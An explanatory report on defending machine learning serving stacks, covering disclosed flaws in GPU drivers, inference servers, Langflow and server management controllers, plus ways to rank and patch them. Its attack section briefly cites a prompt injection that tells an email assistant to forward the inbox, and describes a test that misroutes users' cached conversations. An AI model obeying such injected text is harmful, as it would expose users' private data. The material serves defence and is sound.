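# Hardening machine learning systems against disclosed vulnerabilities and attacks on the software and hardware beneath them

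## What runs beneath a model and how attackers reach it

A trained machine learning model is a large file of numbers called weights. It needs other programs to load it into memory, pass it requests and return the results, and those programs need an operating system, drivers, firmware (the software built into a piece of hardware) and chips. An attacker who breaks into any of these can copy the weights, read what users typed, change the answers or stop the service without having to fool the model. Hardening means making such break-ins rarer and less damaging. This work falls mainly to the operator, the organisation that runs the system, whether or not it built the model.

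### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. It is disclosed when someone makes its existence public, usually under a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue. Most entries also carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score doesn't account for any particular operator's system, so a flaw rated 9 can matter less to one operator than a flaw rated 6. A patch is a software or firmware change that removes the flaw.

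MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), a typical entry, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's graphics processor (GPU) driver, the privileged software through which programs use the GPU. The driver lacked a permission check, so a user could access GPU resources that should have been restricted. Possible results range from a crash to the attacker running code. The entry lists the first safe version for each branch of the driver (595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01 on Linux). It also gives a score of 7.8, based on a fixed set of judgements. The score is lower because the attacker must already have access to the machine, but it remains high because an ordinary account is enough, no other user has to do anything, and the possible harm is rated high in every category.

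Some notices give much less detail. *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026), from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, covers Triton Inference Server, an NVIDIA program for serving models. It lists the affected versions, up to 26.06, and links to other pages for the rest.

Operators most fear remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own program on someone else's machine over a network.

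### Attacking the model and attacking what it runs on

Much of the discussion of AI security concerns inputs that trick a model. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), classes both adversarial examples and prompt injection as evasion attacks, in which the attacker supplies an input designed to make the model fail. An adversarial example might be a photograph with one pixel altered so that an image classifier names the wrong object. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists this technique among many similar ones. A prompt injection might be a line in an email telling an AI assistant to forward the rest of the inbox. Both attacks can work even when every program beneath the model runs as its programmers intended.

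A penetration attack is an intrusion into the software or hardware on which the model runs. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried one out on a test server. They used a known remote code execution flaw in older versions of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, to change which user's stored context the server supplied to the GPU. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same time, and both got a greeting addressed to Alice. The model had correctly processed the data it received, so retraining it would not have prevented the error.

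Intrusions and attacks on the model need different defences. Foundjem and colleagues list firewalls, patching and intrusion detection against intrusions, and measures such as adversarial training against attacks on the model. Adversarial training means training on deceptive inputs so that the model learns to resist them. An operator needs both kinds of defence. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, warned in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) that measures specific to machine learning give only a partial picture of the security work an application needs.

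Deceptive inputs and penetration attacks are sometimes hard to tell apart. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, sent overlapping streams of requests to the serving programs vLLM and SGLang and watched for failures. Every request was valid, and none required administrator access. Some combinations still put one user's content into another user's answer, and one made unrelated users wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of a reply before stalling them altogether. An attacker could do this with an ordinary account, which makes the attack look like a deceptive input. But the flaw is in the serving program and is fixed by patching it, so for an operator's purposes it belongs with penetration attacks.

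### One request, from the web interface to the chip

Suppose a clerk pastes a patient's letter into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The text first reaches a web interface, which includes a login page, an API (the address to which other programs send their requests) and often a gateway that passes traffic to several models. Attackers can break in here through simple errors. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the case of a web server that exposes a configuration file containing the keys the organisation uses to pay for AI services. Whoever finds the file can run up bills in the organisation's name and start to map its internal systems. A malicious change to a widely used gateway library is worse, because it puts the attacker's code in the path of every request.

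The letter then goes to the inference server, a program such as vLLM, SGLang or Triton that loads the trained model and answers requests with it. An attacker who controls this program nearly controls the whole service and can copy the weights, replace the model with a tampered one, read the letter and rewrite the summary. Simply leaving the server without a password lets strangers use expensive GPU time for free. Data can also leak here without an attacker. In 2023 a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat titles and histories, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

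Shi and colleagues point out that this layer is unusual because the inference server's ordinary processor mostly manages requests, deciding which to group together and when to run them, while the content sits in the GPU's memory. Much of that content is in the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far so that the GPU doesn't have to compute them again. An attacker who controls how requests are handled can therefore misdirect private data entirely within the GPU, as happened to Alice, leaving nothing for conventional security tools to detect.

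The inference server calls a framework such as PyTorch, a library that turns the model's layers into calculations for the GPU. The two normally run as a single program, so a flaw in either gives an attacker much the same access.

Operators commonly pack all of this into a container, which is separated from other programs on the same machine but shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. An attacker confined to the container still has access to everything the operator put there, meaning the weights, the live requests and any passwords for databases or other machines. Taking over the kernel gives the attacker control of every container on the machine, because only the kernel keeps them apart.

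The GPU driver makes that step easier than it would be on an ordinary server. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel with kernel privileges, and a container that runs a model on a GPU must be able to call it. The operator can't block that access without cutting the model off from the GPU. CVE-2026-24190 is in this part of the driver. In May 2026, NVIDIA published flaws in the driver, Triton and another serving product. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, told its members that the Linux driver flaws looked the most relevant to them. That makes sense for machines on which many people run their own programs, since any of them could try to exploit a flaw that requires local access.

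Cloud providers usually put a stronger boundary underneath. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a hypervisor is the layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor can reach every customer on that server, rather than just the one whose virtual machine was compromised. GPUs also weaken this boundary, because sharing one GPU among several virtual machines takes extra software on the hypervisor's side. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's version of this software, the Virtual GPU Manager, that could let a malicious virtual machine corrupt the manager's memory and perhaps run code there. In late 2026, attackers used GPU driver flaws to reach a hypervisor at the South Korean provider NHN Cloud, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

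The firmware and the management controller sit below the hypervisor. The controller is a small separate computer on the server board that can control the server even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to reinstall operating systems and restart machines remotely. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used make of controller software, that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an intruder could then install ransomware, tamper with firmware or damage the board's components beyond use. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* explained that security software on the server would not help, because it runs in the operating system and the controller works beneath that.

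This flaw also lets an attacker who can reach the management controller over the network enter beneath the containers and virtual machines, instead of working down through them. Every container and virtual machine above the controller is then compromised.

The last layer is the chip, which computes the summary. Attacks at this level tend to yield information more than control. In a side-channel attack, for example, a program infers the secrets of another program on the same hardware from traces such as timing. Someone with physical access to the server may also be able to read its memory directly. If either attack exposes the letter, the result for the clerk is the same as if a stranger had taken it by breaking into the inference server.

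### How these systems differ from ordinary servers

Very little in that journey is new to security engineers. *Securing the AI Agent* describes the mechanisms as mundane and says the novelty is how much unmonitored software they now affect. That seems right, and it is partly good news, because ordinary defences work on such flaws. But several conditions make those defences harder to apply to machine learning systems than to, say, a web shop.

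The software beneath a model is young and changes constantly. Shi and colleagues counted 7,500 changes to vLLM's code in one year and 244 outside libraries that it loads. They also compared the size of six common components with the number of CVEs recorded for each.

| Component | Role | Lines of code | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Inference server | 146,000 | 31 |
| Triton | Inference server | 78,000 | 7 |
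| PyTorch | Framework | 2.4 million | 18 |
| TensorFlow | Framework | 1.9 million | 439 |
| Transformers | Model library | 615,000 | 4 |
| ONNX | Model format and tools | 128,000 | 4 |

The counts in the last column don't reliably show which software is safer. TensorFlow has about 24 times as many CVE numbers as PyTorch with less code, probably because people searched it harder or filed numbers more readily, rather than because its programmers were that much more careless. If so, a low count elsewhere may just mean that few people have looked. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests this. Eight-hour runs on each inference server, with a tiny model, found 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed.

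The GPU driver is highly privileged and has many flaws. NVIDIA's updates of 30 September 2026 covered 114 CVE numbers, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Of these, 98 were in the GPU driver, and NVIDIA rated 63 of those as high severity. The other 16 were in the software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines. They included the most severe of the 114, a flaw in the Linux version of the Virtual GPU Manager with a score of 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

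Machine learning teams also routinely download and run multi-gigabyte files uploaded by strangers, which a web shop rarely does. Some model formats can carry programs as well as numbers. Foundjem and colleagues examined 854 machine learning code repositories and found dense clusters of vulnerabilities around certain libraries and model-sharing sites, with no effective means of tracking problems or passing patches on to downstream users.

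A GPU server can cost as much as a house, so operators want to keep it busy. Replacing a GPU driver generally means stopping every job on the machine, which then earns nothing while it restarts. Avoiding that lost income seems a weak reason to delay a patch after a break-in, but it is a large part of why known flaws stay open.

Finally, model weights are worth stealing, and an operator cannot recall a stolen copy. The operator can change every password and rebuild every machine after a break-in, but the thief can still run the model without its maker's safeguards or study it at leisure for attacks on the original.

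### The two duties

An operator's main defences are patching and isolation. Patching removes known flaws. Isolation separates the layers so that an intruder who gets into one can reach as little as possible of the others, which limits the damage from flaws that are unknown or not yet patched.

An operator who had installed every available patch by 29 September was still running software that contained all 114 flaws from September. NVIDIA reserved the number CVE-2026-24190 on 21 January 2026 and published the entry on 26 May. Companies can reserve numbers in batches, so the dates don't prove that anyone at NVIDIA knew of the flaw for those four months, but operators couldn't look it up in the CVE catalogue until the entry was published. The catalogue also lags behind what developers know. Of the 10 flaws that developers confirmed for Zhao and colleagues, only 2 had CVE numbers when the paper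 appeared, so an operator relying on the catalogue alone would have missed the other 8.

One financial company relies on isolation to protect its GPU servers, which it keeps on a closed network with no outside connection. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the firm responsible for the servers asks whether it has to patch a driver flaw that an attacker can use only from the machine itself. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes the flaw as a memory error with a score of 8.8 that allows an attacker to run code and steal data.

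A closed network keeps out strangers on the internet, and the score of 8.8 doesn't account for that network. But an attack "from the machine itself" can come from any employee with an account or any program that someone brings in, including a downloaded model. If one of those is hostile, the driver separates it from the rest of the server, and the driver has a published vulnerability. Other boundaries are software too, and can have the same problem. A hypervisor isolates customers from one another until someone finds a flaw like the one that scored 9.9, and then it needs a patch.

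Patching and isolation also make each other more effective. An intruder who starts in the inference server has to find a usable flaw at every boundary on the way to something valuable. Isolation adds boundaries, and patching leaves fewer usable flaws at each. The AMI controller flaw gives an idea of how long operators have to patch. The security firm Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. On 25 June the US government added it to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using and gave federal agencies until 16 July to act. Operators who had patched by early summer were safe from it, and those who kept their management controllers on a network that outsiders couldn't reach were mostly safe too.

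## Finding and ranking the disclosed flaws that apply

A federal agency had to know which of its servers contained an AMI management controller before it could meet the July deadline for the AMI flaw. AMI's software comes inside servers that other manufacturers sell under their own names, so purchase records may not mention it. Much of the work on disclosed flaws comes before anyone installs a patch. The operator lists what it runs, matches the list against published advisories, checks whether the flawed code is present and reachable on its own machines, ranks the remaining flaws and sets a deadline for each.

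### Listing the components

A component inventory lists every software, model and hardware component in a system, with its version. For a chatbot like the clerk's, it covers every layer from the gateway through the GPU driver to the firmware on the GPU, the network card and the management controller. It also includes each model file, with its source and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file).

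Bundled libraries are the hardest part of the inventory. Installing vLLM also installs hundreds of outside libraries, some of which contain further libraries, so an inventory written from memory will be wrong. Scanning tools can produce the list automatically from the package records inside each container, and it makes sense to rerun them at every rebuild because vLLM changes quickly. These tools generally don't cover firmware, so the operator has to get those versions from the management controller or the manufacturer's utilities.

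AI software also tends to be missing from the inventory altogether. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) warns that teams frequently deploy model-serving programs outside the standard security review, and that vulnerability scans often don't cover them until well after a disclosure. If a researcher starts an inference server on a spare GPU for a weekend experiment, the security team probably doesn't know that it needs to track that server.

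For each component, the operator should also record which machine it is on, who can reach that machine and who is responsible for it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now requires federal agencies to identify and tag every system they expose to the public (CISA, 2026). Without that information, an agency can't work out its patching deadlines.

### Matching the list against advisories

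An advisory lists a product and the range of versions that contain the flaw. Comparing it with the inventory is mechanical, and scanners do this for popular software. The comparison fails when the advisory and the inventory use different names for the same code, or when the advisory is wrong.

A vLLM flaw published in February 2026 illustrates the naming problem. According to NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 answered an invalid image with an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random positions in memory so that attackers can't aim at them, and the leaked address cut the positions an attacker had to try from 4 billion to about eight. The leak allowed remote code execution when combined with a separate flaw in an image decoder from OpenCV/FFmpeg, widely used software for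 handling images and video.

An operator whose inventory listed "vLLM" but not its components would have found the leak but missed the decoder flaw. An operator who had bought a packaged product could have missed both, because several Red Hat products contain vLLM under other names. Red Hat added version 3.3 of its AI Inference Server to the entry by name on 29 June, nearly five months after the entry appeared.

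An advisory can also list a version as fixed when it is still vulnerable. In March 2026 the developers of Langflow, a popular open-source program for building AI agents, disclosed CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. Both NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed version 1.8.2 as fixed. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, the security researchers Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) report that they couldn't find the fix among that version's code changes, and that a publicly available attack worked on both the ordinary package and the official container. The fix was in version 1.9.0, which the developers had not yet released. An operator who had upgraded to 1.8.2 would have had a clean scan even though the server was still vulnerable. GitLab's copy of the advisory, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), dates from 17 March and was revised on 26 March, the day Engelberg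 and Ouzan published. By then attackers had been using the flaw for eight days.

The developers' own advisory had the right version number when the two big databases had the wrong one, so it is the one to start from when sources disagree. It can also appear earlier. The developers of LMDeploy, an open-source inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, posted a notice of CVE-2026-33626 on their project page on 18 April 2026. The notice reached GitHub's main advisory list, which scanners and people can search, on 21 April, and Sysdig recorded the first attack twelve and a half hours later. An operator who subscribed to the project page had three and a half days to act before that attack.

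### Flaws that recur from one project to the next

Matching can't find a flaw in the operator's software that has been disclosed only in someone else's. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how often this is likely to happen. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of what they call AI infrastructure, meaning reusable software for training, serving or connecting models. More than half (373) were for building agents, and 149 were for serving models. The field is growing quickly, with 124 of the projects started in 2023, 262 in 2025 and 148 in the first three months of 2026. Many of the projects do the same jobs, such as loading a model or fetching a file from a web address, using separately written code.

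The researchers then gathered 251 vulnerabilities from 18 projects, all disclosed since January 2024. For 232 of them, the public description included what triggered the flaw. The researchers grouped these 232 by what the code was doing and the type of mistake, and found four patterns that stood out across projects.

| Recurring flaw | Vulnerabilities | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that use up the server's resources | 16 | 4 |
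| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Fetching a web address that an attacker supplies | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe loading of model files | 9 | 5 |

These four patterns cover 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities, about a fifth, so most disclosed flaws are not obvious repeats of this kind. But all the disclosures came from 18 projects, and the other 670 probably have some of the same mistakes. The LMDeploy flaw fits the third pattern because the image loader would fetch any address a user gave it, including addresses inside the operator's own network.

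LLaMA-Factory, a program for giving models further training, let users name an adapter (a small add-on file that adjusts a model) and loaded it without a safety check, so a malicious file could run code. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness, reached through a different code path, in ms-swift, another program for the same job.

They found it with a tool they built, INFRASCOPE, which uses language-model agents to search for flaws similar to a known one. The tool first works out what an attacker controls in the known flaw, where that input ends up and which check is missing. It then maps the parts of the target program and searches first in those that do the same job as the flawed part. Finally, it checks each candidate against the code and, where it safely can, tries the attack in an isolated container.

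The researchers tested INFRASCOPE with 8 known flaws and 20 target repositories. They compared it with the general coding agent Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which combines a conventional code scanner with a language model. They judged every candidate by hand.

| Tool | Candidates reported | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Text processed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFRASCOPE | 31 | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 |
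| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 |

INFRASCOPE wastes less of people's time, but it did not find more flaws. About 77% of its reports were correct, compared with 39% for Claude Code, and it processed a seventh as much text. The "missed" column may understate how many flaws each of the three tools missed, because it counts only flaws that at least one of them found. INFRASCOPE found 24 of those 69 flaws, or 35%, and its share of all the flaws present is lower if there were any that all three tools missed.

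Some of the misses occurred because INFRASCOPE was limited to three rounds of searching per repository. In GPT-SoVITS, the repository with the most misses, it reported the relevant candidates after eight rounds, at roughly three times the cost. The tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, and Dong and colleagues expect stronger models to search more thoroughly. Most of the false alarms involved features meant to run code, such as a notebook that executes whatever its authorised user types.

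Across this test and a separate study of the agent program OpenClaw, the tool found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them when the paper appeared, and 4 had CVE numbers. In OpenClaw, one known flaw led the tool to three more.

So a flaw disclosed in one project is a reason to check similar ones, and the operator doesn't need INFRASCOPE to start. After the LMDeploy advisory, the operator of a different inference server could check whether it fetches images from user-supplied addresses and whether it refuses internal ones. Attackers can use the advisory to look for the same flaw, so if nobody knows the answer, switching off image fetching is a sensible compensating measure (a step that reduces the risk while no patch is installed).

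### Checking whether the flawed code is reachable

A flaw can be present on a machine without being exploitable there. Code is reachable if an attacker's input can get to it under the operator's configuration. A vLLM server configured to accept only text, for example, never runs the image decoder. INFRASCOPE classes such cases as "library risk", meaning that the program contains a risky library but offers no path to it. Kodem, a security company, makes the same point about a Langflow flaw whose CVSS score of 9.8 describes only the worst case.

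The operator can answer most of this question from its settings and network rules. Some tools also trace function calls to check whether a path leads from user input to the flawed code. A tool that follows only function calls could miss the flaw in ms-swift, however. The ms-swift web interface assembles a command and has the operating system run it, so no chain of function calls connects the user's input to the unsafe loading code.

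An "unreachable" verdict is therefore a decent reason to delay a patch but not to skip it. The operator should also record why the code is unreachable. If the reason is that image input is off, the verdict no longer holds once someone turns image input on.

### Four ways to rank what is left

Reading most of the relevant advisories is much harder for operators than it used to be. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE numbers for 2026 by 13 November. Another count came to 97,664 the next morning. Either is about double the 48,150 for the whole of 2025. FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for the year, and DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the count passed that figure in September.

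VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. No single laboratory accounts for much of it. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's Glasswing programme with 442 CVE numbers, about 0.5% of the year's total. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find. Disclosures in Google's data rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

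The CVSS score is the oldest way to rank flaws, and every scanner displays it, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The LMDeploy flaw scored only 7.5, as The Hacker News (2026) noted, but attackers were using it within 13 hours. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams also need data on exploitation, exposure and business impact.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is FIRST's attempt to supply part of that. It estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, and FIRST recalculates it daily from signs such as published attack code. This is closer to what an operator wants to know, but the estimate covers attacks anywhere, not the risk to the operator's own server. EPSS also has few signs to work from when a flaw is new and the program is little used. For example, nobody had published any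 attack code when the first attack on LMDeploy arrived.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US list that included the AMI flaw, relies on evidence that attacks have happened. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions that year by 27 November, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. An operator should take a KEV listing very seriously, but a flaw's absence from the list is little evidence that attackers aren't using it. According to the security blog infosecge, an attacker exploited a flaw in marimo, a Python notebook program, 9 hours and 41 minutes after it was disclosed, but CISA listed it 12 days after disclosure.

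It isn't clear how many exploited flaws the KEV catalogue leaves out. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of flaws, which would mean about 1,400 of this year's. Google counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August. The KEV catalogue had added 231 flaws with 2026 CVE numbers by late November. The three organisations are evidently counting different things, so the trend within each count is more useful than a comparison between them.

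Reachability analysis is the only one of the four methods that starts from the operator's own system. It also takes the most work, and it doesn't show whether attackers are interested in a flaw. It works best for moving flaws down a list that the other methods produced.

### The US deadlines

Until 2026, CISA's rules for federal agencies treated every flaw on the KEV list much alike, as Tenable (2026) explains. The AMI and marimo flaws both had a three-week deadline. On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced those rules with a directive, BOD 26-04, that bases the deadline on four questions. They are whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether the affected system is open to untrusted people over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in, and whether a break-in gives them partial or total control of the flawed software. Total disclosure of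 the system's information also counts as total control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations of answers in eight rows.

| On the KEV list | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
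| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, with investigation |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, with investigation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, with investigation |

"Investigation" means checking whether someone has already broken in. CISA's guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, tells agencies to begin this check within two hours of a listing and to save the machine's memory before patching, since switching the machine off would erase it. Taking a server off the internet can extend the deadline from 3 days to 14 or 60.

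Agencies had 180 days to comply, which works out to 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting very short deadlines before then. runZero, a company that maps networks, counted 31 KEV entries with three-day deadlines when the directive came out. On 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a deadline that expired two days later in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. The directive binds only federal agencies, though CISA recommends its approach to everyone.

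Three days is far faster than most organisations manage. Paubox reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the KEV list, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix was 43 days. The new rules are meant to free up time for urgent flaws by letting the rest wait. When CISA analysed one large agency, 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Sorting flaws this way seems a better use of people's time than setting a three-week deadline for everything on the list.

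Agencies still need answers to the four questions. Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published the necessary ratings for only 45.8% of CVE numbers, leaving agencies to judge automation and impact themselves for the rest. The gap is real, although Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells ratings that fill it.

The timetable also has no questions about reachability or about people who already have accounts, and both matter on a shared GPU machine.

 

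### A worked ranking

Suppose a hospital group runs a public chatbot and, on its internal network, a GPU machine that forty researchers share. The group's scanner reports three flaws. The figures are invented.

Flaw A is in the remote-control feature of a training framework on the researchers' machine. It would give an attacker total control, and attackers could automate the attack, but the hospital has the feature switched off. Flaw B is in the GPU driver on the same machine. Anyone with an account could use it to take total control, but they could not automate the attack. Flaw C is in the inference server behind the chatbot. It exposes only some of the server's data, but attackers are already exploiting it with automated attacks.

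| Flaw | CVSS score | EPSS | On the KEV list | Publicly exposed | CISA's timetable | Hospital's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, training framework | 9.8 | 12% | No | No | 60 days | Next rebuild |
| B, GPU driver | 8.8 | 1% | No | No | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| C, inference server | 7.5 | 60% | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 1 day |

The order is A, B, C by CVSS score and C, A, B by both EPSS and CISA's timetable. The hospital chooses C, B, A. C comes first because strangers are attacking it now. B comes before A because forty people and every program they download can reach the driver, whereas A is in the remote control feature, which is off. If a researcher turns that feature on, A moves above B the same day.

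### How soon attacks begin

Recent attacks on AI software have begun within a day of disclosure, which supports the hospital's one-day deadline for C. Sysdig runs honeypots, decoy servers that exist to attract attackers, and it recorded an attack on LMDeploy 12 hours and 31 minutes after disclosure. For Langflow, SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the first attempts came within 20 hours of disclosure and the first theft of sensitive data shortly before 25 hours. The early Langflow traffic looked like automated probing, but Sysdig was confident that criminals rather than researchers were responsible, partly because the attackers downloaded further malicious programs.

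The LMDeploy attacker spent eight minutes using the image loader to look for databases and cloud passwords behind the server. LMDeploy is much less popular than vLLM, but its relative obscurity did little to protect it. Under CISA's present timetable, the deadline for fixing a flaw like this on an exposed server would be 14 days if the agency rated the impact as partial and 3 days if total, and both deadlines would have fallen long after the attack.

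These are striking cases that a security company chose to publicise, so they are weak evidence about the typical flaw. The intervals are longer in broader data. Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its KEV listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, so the attacks began sooner than these figures imply.

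Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates the mean time to exploit at minus 7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The same measure was 63 days in 2018, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026). But it covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used in secret for months can bring the average below zero. Patching quickly can still stop attackers who start from the advisory, as those who reached Langflow and LMDeploy did.

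AI's effect on this speed is harder to establish than its effect on the number of flaws found. Sysdig argues that a detailed advisory now works as a prompt, because it names the file and the missing check, and a language model can write the attack from there. That is plausible, and it would explain how someone attacked LMDeploy without any published attack code. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation during 2026 mainly to attackers quickly turning disclosed flaws into attacks, and they think AI may be making this easier. Yet Kutscher writes that most successful break-ins in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. The trend also began before current models. According to a project cited by SC Media, 44% of exploited flaws were first attacked within 24 hours of disclosure by 2023.

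### What each day of delay costs

A simple formula turns these times into a chance of compromise:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × days)

Here P is the probability of at least one successful attack, the rate is the average number of successful attacks per day on an unpatched server, and exp is the exponential function. At an invented rate of 0.05 a day, or one successful attack every 20 days on average, the server has about a 95% chance of getting through any one day without one. Its chance of getting through 14 days is 0.95 to the 14th power, or a little under a half. The exponential does the same calculation for attacks that can arrive at any moment.

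| Days unpatched | Chance of compromise at 0.05 attacks a day |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 14 | 50% |
| 43 | 88% |

The last row uses the median time that organisations took to fix a KEV flaw in 2025. At a tenth of the rate, a flaw left unpatched for 14 days has about a 7% chance of being attacked, which is lower than the chance after 2 days at the full rate. This is why organisations can let some flaws wait while patching others overnight. But the risks of waiting add up across flaws. If ten flaws on one server each attract 0.005 attacks a day, their combined rate is 0.05, and the server again has a 50% chance of being attacked within two weeks.

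The formula assumes that attacks arrive independently and at a constant rate, that every attack counted in the rate succeeds, and that the patch removes the risk completely. It also leaves out break-ins before disclosure. The constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because attacks often surge just after an advisory. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rate is 0.3 a day for the first two days and 0.02 a day afterwards. The chance of compromise is then 45% after 2 days and 57% after 14, so an operator who patches on the third day has already been exposed to most of the 14-day risk.

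The percentages are useful for comparing options but not as forecasts, because nobody knows the true rate for a particular server. Halving the rate, for example by restricting who can reach the server, lowers the risk as much as halving the delay, and an operator can often change a network rule within minutes of reading the advisory.

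## Installing patches on serving software, drivers and firmware

A new network rule can cut the risk within minutes, but the flaw stays on the machine until someone installs the patch. Patching an inference server means replacing a program that people are using. A patch to a GPU driver, a hypervisor or firmware usually requires clearing all work off the machine first, which is more disruptive and takes longer to plan.

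### The vLLM video flaw

With CVE-2026-22778, the vLLM flaw from February 2026, an attacker could run code on the server by combining a leaked memory address with an overflow in a video decoder. vLLM reads video with OpenCV, and a malicious video could make the decoder bundled with OpenCV write past the end of the memory reserved for it.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the combination a severity score of 9.8. A vLLM server has no login by default, so the attacker needed no account. Setting an API key (a password that programs send with each request) didn't help, because one of the server's addresses processed the video before checking the key. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), reviewers who assessed the flaw on 3 February recorded no known attacks but judged that attackers could automate one.

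Version 0.14.1 fixed both the leak and the overflow. The developers had added the first part of the fix to vLLM's public code on 9 January, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, but they didn't publish the advisory until 2 February. During those 24 days, anyone who studied the code changes could have worked out that there was a flaw, while operators who waited for advisories had no reason to update quickly.

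### What operators could do before upgrading

Few operators can safely replace a busy server within an hour of reading an advisory, so most needed some other protection until they could patch. Orca Security, a cloud security company, suggested four measures, some much more effective than others.

Switching off video works best. According to GitLab's advisory, a server without a video model is not affected. A hospital whose chatbot reads only letters would lose nothing by switching it off. A server that accepts images but not video can still leak the address, but the attacker cannot reach the faulty decoder.

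Allowing only known users to reach the server over the network reduces the number of possible attackers, but it does not protect against people already inside the network or a hijacked program on a neighbouring machine.

Orca Security also recommends setting an API key but concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Since the attack works before the server checks the key, the key doesn't seem to protect against someone who has read the advisory.

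Monitoring logs can reveal that an attacker has already broken in, though it doesn't prevent attacks. The signs include memory addresses in error logs, unexpected programs started by an inference server, and connections from the server to unfamiliar machines. If any of these appear, patching isn't enough because it doesn't remove an intruder. Orca Security advises disconnecting the machine from the network, saving its logs and memory, and replacing every password and key that an attacker could have found on it.

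Whichever measure the operator picks, someone should record it, along with the patch that will make it unnecessary. Otherwise a colleague who doesn't know why video is off may turn it back on.

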